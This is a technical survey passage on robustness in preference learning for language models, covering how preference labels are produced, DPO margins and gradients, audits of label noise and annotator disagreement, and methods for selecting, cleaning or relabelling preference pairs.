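# Data-centric robustness in preference learning: selecting, reweighting and distributionally robust training on uncertain preference data

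## Preference data and the ways it can mislead

After a language model learns to continue text, developers train it further to make it useful and safe to talk to. Much of this training uses comparisons, in which a judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer then trains the model to produce more responses like the one picked. This approach suits qualities that can't be checked against an answer key, such as whether a story keeps moving or an explanation fits a beginner. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, the preferred ("chosen") response and the other ("rejected") response. Public datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs. Some of the labels are mistakes, some are nearly random, and some accurately record the tastes of people who differ from the model's intended users.

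### How a pair gets its label

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a careful procedure for human labelling, which Nvidia used to build a dataset of 40,476 comparisons. The team took prompts that people had sent to real chatbots, collected answers from two different models, and asked three to five annotators to compare them on a six-step scale, from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better". Annotators could also reject both answers as invalid, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. For each comparison, the team kept the three judgements that agreed most. It discarded the comparison if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. It treated comparisons whose average rounded to zero as ties and left them out of training.

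Human judgement is slow and expensive, so many datasets use a language model as the judge. In UltraFeedback, which covers 63,967 prompts, GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the usual version of the dataset takes the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the other three. The rejected response may therefore have scored almost as well as the chosen one. The same paper also gets labels from PairRM, a small, cheaper model that compares two responses directly. More commonly, developers use a reward model, which is trained on earlier preference pairs to give each response a numerical score.

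*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) surveys evidence that automated judges favour longer responses, responses from their own model family, and whichever response comes first. Repeating a comparison with the order swapped exposes the position bias, but averaging repeated judgements does not remove the preference for longer responses.

### From a label to a gradient

Training needs a rule that connects labels to something a model can learn. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

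P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. This rule is a simplification. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons, and that a single reward function cannot describe annotators who want different things.

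Developers train a reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the pairs. The reward-model margin is the difference between the trained model's scores for the two responses in a pair. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model as it was at the start of this training.

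Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the policy (the language model's distribution over responses) that best trades reward against the penalty:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The Z term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley–Terry model then needs nothing except log-probabilities:

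m = β log[π(chosen | x)/π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x)/π_ref(rejected | x)]

φ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m))

The implicit margin is m, and the logistic loss φ(m) is the DPO loss on one pair. A positive m means that training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference model, more than that of the rejected one. Unlike the margin from a finished reward model, m changes at every training step. Some datasets supply a third measure, the annotators' rating of how strongly they preferred the chosen response, and the three measures can disagree.

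How hard does a single pair pull on the model? Differentiating φ gives −σ(−m), so each pair pushes m upwards with weight σ(−m).

| Implicit margin m | Loss φ(m) | Gradient weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

Every pair starts at m = 0 because the model and its reference copy are initially identical. Later in training, a pair that the model ranks against the label (m = −2) has almost nineteen times the weight of one that it clearly ranks in agreement with the label (m = 3). A pair's actual effect on the update also depends on how sensitive m is to the model's parameters, which varies from pair to pair.

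Focusing training on pairs the model still gets wrong helps when the labels are clean, but it does harm when a label is flipped. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) followed DPO training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 training pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and tracked the pairs that another language model had judged to be mislabelled. After 100 steps, these suspect pairs had nearly the same loss as clean pairs. After 1,200 steps, their loss was 0.955, compared with 0.543 for clean pairs, and the model's ranking agreed with the label in only 41% of suspect pairs, compared with 71% of clean ones. The model had learned from the rest of the data to contradict most of the suspect labels, while the loss kept increasing their weight.

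A correctly labelled pair from someone with unusual tastes could also end up with a negative margin and a rising weight, and the value of m alone would not distinguish it from a mistake. Some methods for robust preference learning discount such pairs to protect the model from labelling errors, while others emphasise them to protect people whom the data under-represent.

### Five problems in one distribution

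It helps to ask which part of the data has gone wrong. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the distribution behind a preference dataset as a product:

P(x, y₁, y₂, label) = μ(x) · π(y₁ | x) π(y₂ | x) · p(label | x, y₁, y₂)

The factor μ is the distribution of prompts, π is the distribution of responses from the sampled model, and p is the probability that each response wins.

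**Flipped labels** distort only p, the probability that a response wins its comparison. If a share ε of labels is swapped at random, the response wins in the data with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). At a flip rate of 20%, a 90% preference shows up as 74%. The same response is still preferred, but the preference looks weaker than it was among the judges.

**Near-ties** are comparisons where the true p is close to one half, so a single recorded label is close to a coin toss even without any labelling error. They can come from two responses of similar quality or from a prompt so vague that judgements vary widely. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, model this variation by dividing the reward gap by a noise scale for each prompt. With a gap of 2, the higher-reward response is preferred with probability 88% at a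 noise scale of 1 and 62% at a scale of 4. Win rates alone cannot separate the two causes, because multiplying the gap and the noise scale by the same number leaves every probability unchanged.

Real disagreement between people can look like a near-tie. Suppose half the annotators prefer the more detailed answer with probability 90% and the other half with probability 10%. The pooled figure is 50%, even though both groups have strong preferences. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that two-way comparisons cannot recover such hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed.

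**Changed group proportions** alter the pooled p even when no individual's preferences change. Suppose one group prefers the detailed answer 90% of the time and another prefers it 20% of the time. If the first group supplies 80% of the training labels, the detailed answer wins 76% of comparisons. If that group makes up only 30% of the eventual users, the detailed answer wins only 41%, so the majority preference reverses even though the data contain no errors.

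**Changed prompts** affect μ, the prompt factor. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) sorted the prompts of several open datasets by task. Mathematics made up 29% of the collection called ORPO and 17% of TuluDPO, while editing, role-play, brainstorming and planning each made up 2% to 6% of every general dataset. A model can learn these labels perfectly and still have trained on very few of the kinds of request an editor will make. The response factor can also be too narrow, when the data contain only the kinds of answer that older or weaker models wrote. Coverage is the extent to which the training data contain the prompts and responses that matter in deployment.

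These problems also occur together. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2025), Yeh, Wang and colleagues cite research finding that older users ask more about elections and travel than younger users do. Recruiting different annotators can therefore change the prompts as well as the labels.

### What audits have found

The highest estimates of label error come from relabelling studies. Yeh and colleagues asked three members of their laboratory to relabel 160 pairs from HH-RLHF, with the added options "both are good" and "both are bad". By majority vote, the rejected response was better in 25% of pairs, and both were bad in another 25%. The three agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so the first 25% measures how often one fallible set of judges contradicted another. Where the relabellers disagreed with each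 other, the team attributed only 2% of cases to plain mislabelling and most of the rest to subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds for the same criterion.

The larger audit by Song and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as arbitrator and showed it each pair beside the neighbouring pair that most contradicted it. It judged the label wrong in 14.9% of randomly drawn HH-RLHF training pairs and 18.4% of random test pairs. A separate audit in the same work found a rate of 19.7% for random training pairs. The choice of arbitrator matters at least as much. When two models from other companies re-examined the test cases, all three models agreed on only 48%, mainly because they differed in how strictly they judged labels.

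Djuhera and colleagues found a similar range in other datasets when they used a reward model to score both responses in every pair. The chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. The other 20–30% can't be read as the rate of labelling errors, because the reward model can also be wrong, and it would disagree with the label about half the time when the two responses are almost equally good.

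Disagreement between annotators is at least as common as these apparent errors. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual judgements behind two datasets that had published only combined labels. They excluded pairs where no annotator had more than a slight preference, and still found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. More than three quarters of these disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. The researchers classified the causes by hand and agreed only moderately on the categories (kappa about 0.6), so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the result makes it unlikely that most dissenting labels are mistakes.

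Published agreement scores can hide disagreement between annotators when they are calculated after filtering. Zhang and colleagues measured a weighted kappa of 0.389 in the raw HelpSteer2 judgements. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the dataset's own paper, reports that agreement on helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after filtering that kept the three closest annotations and removed untrusted annotators. HelpSteer3-Preference reaches 0.890, also after outliers and contested pairs were removed. These filtered scores describe only the data that was kept, and removing people who disagree raises them whether or not those people were wrong.

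People also sometimes disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. If every comparison had a settled answer and people made mistakes independently each time, that rate would imply a 20% error rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is tiny, and consistency was lower for "slightly better" choices, which suggests that near-ties are part of the explanation. The paper uses only the "much better" choices to test its models.

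*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) measured how often an annotator gave closely similar items scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. This happened in 19.9% of candidate cases in the PRISM dataset and 35.7% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The PluriHarms figure overstates the instability because four of the seven prompt pairs behind it differed in real ways. On the three equivalent pairs, 29.2% of ratings were more than 15 points apart. Annotators whose scores are unstable may still choose consistently between two responses.

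### Corruption and distribution shift

Flipped labels are a form of corruption, in which the training data contain errors and the target is the clean version of the same data. Changes in prompts or group proportions are distribution shift, in which the data may be accurate for one setting but the model has to work in another. Near-ties are neither, since their labels reflect annotators' real judgments but carry little information. How to classify disagreement depends on whose preferences the model should follow. Dissenting labels are noise to remove if the target is the majority's view, but they are evidence of what people prefer if the target is the whole population.

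Protecting against corrupted labels does not protect against distribution shift, or vice versa. If only 2% of a dataset's prompts are about editing, correcting every flipped label does not change that share, and rebalancing the prompts does not correct any labels. The remedies can also work against each other. Suppose 5% of pairs favour terse answers and the rest favour long ones. A method built for corruption would reduce the weight of that 5%, which helps if those labels are mistakes but does harm if 40% of users turn out to prefer terse answers. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a common tool against shift, minimises the worst expected loss over an ambiguity set, which contains the distributions within a chosen radius ρ of the training distribution. When that set allows shifts in the whole data distribution, the worst case puts more weight on pairs with high loss, which tend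 to include those with flipped labels.

Cleaning preference data can itself introduce a shift. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on average than consistent ones did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter was not simply removing a recognisable group, but the remaining labels reflected a stricter standard of harm. The researchers leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered data would be better.

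## Choosing preference pairs by margin and difficulty

The simplest way to deal with unreliable preference data is to leave some of it out. A developer scores and ranks the pairs, keeps one part of the ranking, and trains on it with the ordinary DPO loss. This effectively gives each pair a weight of 1 or 0 before training begins. The hard part is choosing the score and which part of the ranking to keep. In some published experiments, the best models came from training on the pairs with the largest margins, while in others they came from pairs with the smallest or intermediate margins.

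### Three scores and what they cost

The reward-model margin takes less compute than any other score. An existing reward model scores each response once, which makes 2N passes for N pairs, and the results can be reused for any language model. If a dataset already has numerical ratings, as UltraFeedback does, the gap between the two ratings can substitute for the margin without running a reward model. A negative margin means the reward model gives the rejected response the higher score.

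The implicit margin takes more preparation. It is zero for every pair at the start of DPO, so the developer first needs a model that has had some preference training. Scoring takes 4N passes, because the trained model and its reference model must each process both responses. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 random pairs and use its margins to choose data for larger models. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split the dataset in half and train a model on each half. They do this three times, so each pair gets scores from three models that did not train on it. The six half-size runs take about as much compute as three runs on the full dataset.

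The third score, influence, estimates how much training on a pair would lower the loss on a separate validation set. Computing it requires gradients as well as forward passes. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed about ten hours on one H100 processor to compute it for 5,000 pairs and a 1-billion-parameter model.

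Implicit margins and reward-model margins often rank the same data differently. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between them, and some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative reward-model margins. Implicit margins from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of one model agreed much more closely with each other.

### The case for large margins

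Suppose a judge's choice between two responses depends on the margin, meaning the true reward gap between them, plus a random error. If the margin is 3, the judge picks the worse response only when the error exceeds 3 in the wrong direction, while an error just over 0.2 is enough if the margin is 0.2. Pairs with large margins should therefore have more reliable labels.

Deng and colleagues also argue that labelling errors make preferences look weaker than they are, so a model trained on all the data learns reward gaps that are too small. Keeping pairs with large observed margins biases the gaps upward, because it favours pairs where the error happened to add to the true gap. The two biases offset each other but do not necessarily cancel. If the remaining pairs are so clear that a model can rank them all correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its rewards, so training needs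 early stopping or regularisation.

Their method, BeeS, favours pairs that look clear by more than one measure. It clips each margin to a fixed range and rescales it to a number p between 0 and 1, a rough probability that the label is right. With two margins, it combines these numbers as if the sources were independent:

P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

Two values of 0.9 give a P of 0.99, whereas 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.69, so one low value keeps a pair from ranking near the top. BeeS keeps the pairs with the highest P.

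The team compared selection rules by training Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets: TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. GPT-4 judged the results, shown here as win rates in per cent.

| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest reward-model margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Reward-model margins near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
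| Most negative reward-model margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on pairs with strongly negative margins did the most harm, while pairs with margins near zero were only moderately worse than random ones. Neither the implicit margin nor the reward-model margin was reliable alone. Selecting pairs with the largest implicit margins produced a worse summariser than random selection did, and selecting those with the largest reward-model margins gave no benefit on HH-RLHF. BeeS ranked first or close to first on all three datasets.

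For larger models, the team kept 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of UltraFeedback, and tested on AlpacaEval 2. This benchmark compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.5% with the BeeS subset, 17.3% with the full dataset and 12.3% with 6,000 random pairs. Qwen-2.5-14B gained much less over the full dataset, with 50.2% against 50.0%, although its raw win rate rose by 2.9 points.

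Gao and colleagues arrive at a similar rule by considering difficulty. They call a pair difficult if DPO models not trained on it have a high loss on it. The loss φ(m) falls as the implicit margin m rises, so the easiest pairs have the largest implicit margins. Models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned 300 test pairs in much the same order across different training subsets and random seeds, so difficulty seems to be partly a property of the pair.

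Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback and trains on it from easy to hard. Compared with DPO on all the data, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. Raw win rates rose more, from 12.5% to 28.9% and from 15.5% to 25.3% respectively, which fits the team's observation that the method favours longer responses.

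Gao and colleagues argue that most difficult pairs have correct labels but require distinctions too subtle for the model. To test this, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a small, carefully curated dataset, and performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. This makes it unlikely that most of the labels were wrong, but a substantial minority could still have been. If a quarter were wrong, flipping every label in the group would create more errors than it removed. A more selective test on UltraFeedback, which used a reward model to choose which labels to flip, raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate by only 0.3 points.

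If difficulty is relative to the model, larger models should be able to use more of the data. On the same curated dataset, the best share to keep rose from 64% for a Qwen-2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

Other selection experiments also favour large margins. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three bands by the gap between GPT-4's ratings of the two responses, then trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each band. Win rates fell as the gap narrowed. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, show that larger and more consistent reward differences make a reward model's measured training loss a better estimate of its expected loss. Filtering by reward difference improved accuracy in their tests on three open models.

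### The case for small implicit margins

A pair that a model already ranks correctly by a wide margin adds little to its training. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) bases its method on the gradient weight σ(−m), which shrinks as the margin m grows. Among pairs whose labels match the model's ranking, those with the smallest margins therefore have the largest weights, and the model is also least certain about them.

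The team computed implicit margins with a Llama-3 model already trained with DPO. It then used the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins to train a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from the Tulu 3 project. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o.

| Dataset | Size | Smallest 10% of margins | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
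| Skywork | 77,000 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The method beat random selection on every dataset, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. On Skywork, a random tenth also beat the full dataset, so part of the method's advantage over the full dataset there came from training on less data. The selected tenth also produced better reward models than a random tenth, but it beat training on all the data for only one of the four datasets. On Skywork, scoring, selection and DPO together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on the full dataset. The 83 minutes exclude the time spent training the scoring model.

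The gradient argument assumes positive margins, and Qi and colleagues describe negative ones as undesirable because they suggest a reversed preference. But their procedure selects pairs from the lowest margin upwards, so it takes the most negative margins first. If more than a tenth of the pairs have negative margins, the selected tenth consists entirely of pairs that the scoring model ranks in the opposite order to the label. Pairs like these were among the worst training data in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

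Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, also look for pairs that the model has yet to learn, but they try to avoid contradictory ones. If DPO fitted a reward model perfectly, the implicit margin would equal the reward-model margin. The difference between the two is therefore a measure of what remains to be learned:

alignment potential = |reward-model margin| − |m|

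The absolute values make a large difference when the two models disagree. In one example, the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2, while the implicit margin was −5.5. Without the absolute values, the score would be 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. With them, it is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Pairs with a large reward-model margin and an implicit margin near zero score highest.

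In tests on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, training on the top 40% of pairs by alignment potential produced better models than training on the top 40% by either margin alone. The rule protects against a faulty reward model by giving a low rank to pairs where the language model's margin strongly contradicts the reward model's. But it also gives a low rank to correct labels that contradict something the language model has learned wrongly.

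### Estimating a pair's effect on validation loss

Margins measure how a model ranks one pair, whereas influence estimates whether training on that pair would help with others. For a small training step, the drop in validation loss is roughly proportional to the dot product of two gradients: the pair's own and the average over the validation set. For DPO, Zhang and colleagues obtain the following, apart from a constant factor:

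influence ∝ σ(−m) · ⟨v, g(chosen) − g(rejected)⟩

Here g is the gradient of a response's log-probability, and v is the average of σ(−mᵢ)[g(chosenᵢ) − g(rejectedᵢ)] over the validation pairs. The factor σ(−m) is the gradient weight, and the dot product measures whether the pair pushes the model in the same direction as the validation pairs do on average. A mislabelled pair can have a gradient weight close to 1 but a negative influence, so a large gradient alone does not justify keeping a pair.

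The same pair can help one model and harm another because every term in this formula depends on the model being trained. The margin m reflects what the model has already learned, v gives more weight to validation pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, and the gradients depend on its parameters.

To find out which influence values are useful, the team trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then split those pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on test pairs and made their average margin negative. With the highest third, the test loss fell and then rose again while the average margin kept growing, which suggests that the model gained very large margins on a few pairs while its margins fell on many others. Only the middle third steadily improved both measures. The researchers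 attribute the problem with the highest values to overfitting the validation set, which is an imperfect sample of human preferences.

Computing exact influence is too slow for large models, so the final method uses two faster scores: the implicit margin, and the pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a model aligned on the validation set. It keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both. For the 1-billion-parameter model, scoring took five minutes instead of ten hours, not counting the time to train the validation-aligned model. On Pythia-410M, the approximate and exact versions gave similar win rates on UltraFeedback test prompts (86.1% and 85.4%).

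After training on 64% of the preference pairs, Llama-3.1-8B won 87.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons against its own checkpoint from before preference training. Its win rate was 83.8% with an equally large subset chosen by a reward model and 78.4% with all the pairs. For Qwen3-8B, the win rates were 71.5%, 69.4% and 63.9%, in the same order. The simple reward-model filter thus achieved more than half of the first subset's improvement over full-data training.

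The same experiments show how a subset's value can depend on the model. Training on 64% of the data, chosen by GPT-4's scores, raised Llama's win rate on Vicuna-Bench from 73.8% to 80.3% but lowered Qwen3's from 62.1% to 52.2%. Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

The result also depends on the validation set, which in these experiments was a fifth of UltraFeedback. The method therefore favoured pairs consistent with the rest of that dataset. If the validation pairs came from a group with different preferences, v would point in a different direction and that group's training pairs would move up the ranking.

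### Why the findings conflict

The disagreement comes partly from different meanings of a "hard" pair. A low implicit margin can be close to zero or strongly negative. In Deng and colleagues' main comparison, models trained on pairs with near-zero implicit margins scored 3 to 6 points lower than models trained on randomly selected pairs, and those trained on pairs with the most negative margins scored 27 to 52 points lower. The choice of margin also matters, because a reward-model margin near zero suggests that the responses are about equally good, while an implicit margin near zero may only mean that the model has not yet learned the difference.

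Deng et al., Gao et al. and Qi et al. all used UltraFeedback but made conflicting recommendations, so differences between datasets can't fully explain the disagreement. Datasets still affect how well a score works. Pairs with the largest implicit margins were among the best choices on HH-RLHF but among the worst on TL;DR.

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues isolate the effect of difficulty by treating a reward model as an oracle whose scores are correct. They tested selection for reward models, DPO and group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method. In all three, easier pairs, those with larger reward gaps, gave better results than harder ones, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset. The advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Since easy pairs did better even when their scores were assumed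 to be correct, they probably have benefits beyond avoiding wrong labels. These experiments rank pairs by reward gap, so they do not directly test the case for small implicit margins.

Model capacity also seems to matter. Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs had the greatest advantage with smaller models, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models can use more of the data. Hard pairs may not be beyond a small model's ability, however. Deng and colleagues found that models trained only on negative-margin pairs lowered their loss as quickly as models trained only on positive-margin pairs. Since the models could fit negative-margin pairs separately, much of these pairs' apparent difficulty may come from contradicting other pairs.

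Subset size is also a problem in Qi and colleagues' comparison of their method with Selective DPO. On UltraFeedback, Selective DPO reached 16.7%, below the 17.5% of random selection, but it was limited to 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues recommend 50% for this dataset and found that keeping too little leaves only the simplest pairs. Qi and colleagues also used a scoring model that had already completed preference training, while Gao and colleagues trained theirs on the dataset they were filtering.

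The evidence favours large margins for DPO on a fixed dataset, at least for models with up to about 14 billion parameters. Several teams have found that choosing large-margin pairs improves on random selection, and the improvements are larger than those from choosing pairs with small implicit margins. However, most of the tests use language models as judges, and GPT-4 also produced UltraFeedback's labels. Training on GPT-4's clearest preferences could therefore raise a model's scores from similar judges more than it improves the model for people.

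### Building pairs from many samples

A developer who generates new responses can choose the margin directly. A common method samples about five responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the best with the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests larger samples of 200 and 400 responses per prompt. It selects seven positions in the reward distribution (the minimum, maximum, mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean) and tries all 21 pairings.

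The best results on AlpacaEval 2 came from choosing a rejected response with a reward two standard deviations below the mean, instead of the one with the lowest reward. Win rates then improved with more samples, whereas they fell under the usual rule of pairing the best and worst responses, because the model overfitted to these extreme pairs.

If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of five responses lies on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 200 lies about 2.7 below. A response that bad may be garbled or irrelevant, and learning to avoid it teaches the model little about the difference between a good answer and a mediocre one. A wide margin is therefore useful only if the rejected response is still a plausible answer. Among 200 samples, only four or five fall more than two standard deviations below the mean, so the better rule skips just the worst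 2% or so.

A pair with a large margin under one reward model can be nearly tied under another. Deng and colleagues found many such cases among newly generated pairs and used BeeS to select 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs built in each of three training rounds. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's final win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2 to 4 points, depending on whether the measure controlled for length.

### Choosing pairs before annotation

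Developers can also select pairs before paying for labels. An unlabelled pair has no chosen or rejected response, so its implicit margin has a size but no sign. Developers can still look for margins near zero, where a new label is most likely to be informative. Huang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Yang and colleagues in which small implicit margins gave better results. However, annotators may spend their time comparing two equally good responses.

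Another approach is to select prompts instead of pairs. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) scores each prompt by how much the predicted win probability varies across pairs of sampled responses. If all the responses are equally good, every probability is 50% and the variance is zero. In a test with human labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance produced a better model than training on the full dataset, where the best checkpoint had used more than six times as much data. Selecting half the prompts by variance also beat selecting half by reward gap, especially when a weaker reward model supplied the scores.

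### What selection does to the data mix

These rules select pairs without regard to task, so they can change the mix of tasks. Suppose that 4% of 60,000 pairs are editing requests, and that the two edits in each pair are usually close in quality, so only 5% of these pairs have margins in the top tenth of the dataset. The 6,000 selected pairs then include 120 editing requests, and their share falls from 4% to 2%. Selecting the top tenth within each task would preserve the original proportions.

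In open DPO datasets, Djuhera and colleagues found that both chosen and rejected responses tend to receive higher rewards on more difficult prompts. Keeping only pairs whose chosen response scores above a fixed reward threshold would therefore favour difficult prompts. The margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, so any increase they share cancels out.

An average score can hide large changes in particular skills. Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on a selected tenth of the Skywork dataset. Its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons was 78%, compared with 69% for a model trained on the full dataset, but its accuracy on reasoning was only 61%, compared with 84%. A model trained on a random tenth reached 63% on reasoning, so most of the loss came from using less data, and the selection rule did not prevent it.

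Pang and colleagues apply DPO to the clearer pairs in UltraFeedback. They then use the other 7,387 pairs, whose rating gaps are below 0.5, for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. This step raises the probability of the chosen response without pushing down the rejected one. It also avoids DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both responses, which often occurs when they are nearly identical. The combination outperformed ordinary DPO on three benchmarks with language-model judges.

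Selection also changes whose preferences remain in the data. When two groups of equal size disagree, their comparisons look like near-ties, and a filter that keeps only large margins will remove both groups' labels. If one group is a small minority, a model trained on the whole dataset will tend to give that group's pairs negative implicit margins. BeeS and Selective DPO would discard many of these pairs, while Qi and colleagues' ranking would put them near the top, together with the labelling errors.

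The HH-RLHF audit by Song and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many correct labels a margin filter might remove. Late in training, their model ranked 59% of suspect pairs and 29% of clean pairs against the label, which gives those pairs negative margins. If 15% of all labels are wrong, those rates imply about 26% of the pairs with negative margins are mislabelled. Removing every pair with a negative margin would then discard nearly three correctly labelled pairs for every mislabelled one.

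## Removing or relabelling suspect pairs before training

Margin-based selection picks the pairs a model can learn most from. Data cleaning has the narrower aim of finding and dealing with wrong labels before training. A detector marks some pairs as suspect, and the developer then drops them, swaps their chosen and rejected responses, or sends them back to annotators. The result is an ordinary dataset that works with DPO, reward modelling or any other training method. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) simulated several kinds of labelling error in summary and dialogue data and found that filtering was the most effective remedy.

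### Dropping, reversing and relabelling

Suppose 200 of a dataset's 1,000 pairs have flipped labels. A detector catches 80% of the flipped pairs and wrongly marks 10% of the clean ones, so it marks 160 flipped pairs and 80 clean pairs. The last row of the table assumes that annotators relabel the marked pairs and are right 80% of the time.

| Treatment of marked pairs | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Error rate |
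|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Drop | 760 | 40 | 5.3% |
| Reverse | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| Relabel | 1,000 | 88 | 8.8% |

Dropping the suspect pairs gives the lowest error rate but leaves 720 correct labels, while reversing them leaves 880. As a rough rule for random errors, n pairs with error rate e are worth about n(1 − 2e)² clean pairs. By this rule, the dataset is worth 608 clean pairs after dropping and 578 after reversing, so the two treatments differ less in value than in error rate.

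Reversing the marked pairs reduces the number of errors only if more than half of them are really flipped. In the example, two thirds are. If only 5% of the labels were flipped, the same detector would mark 40 flipped pairs and 95 clean ones. Reversing them would raise the error rate from 5% to 10.5%, while dropping them would lower it to 1.2%.

### How detectors find suspect pairs

A common way to detect suspect pairs is to have existing reward models vote on each label. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, use a committee of six public models. Each votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. The committee marks a pair when all six models vote against its label or, in a looser version of the rule, when more than half do.

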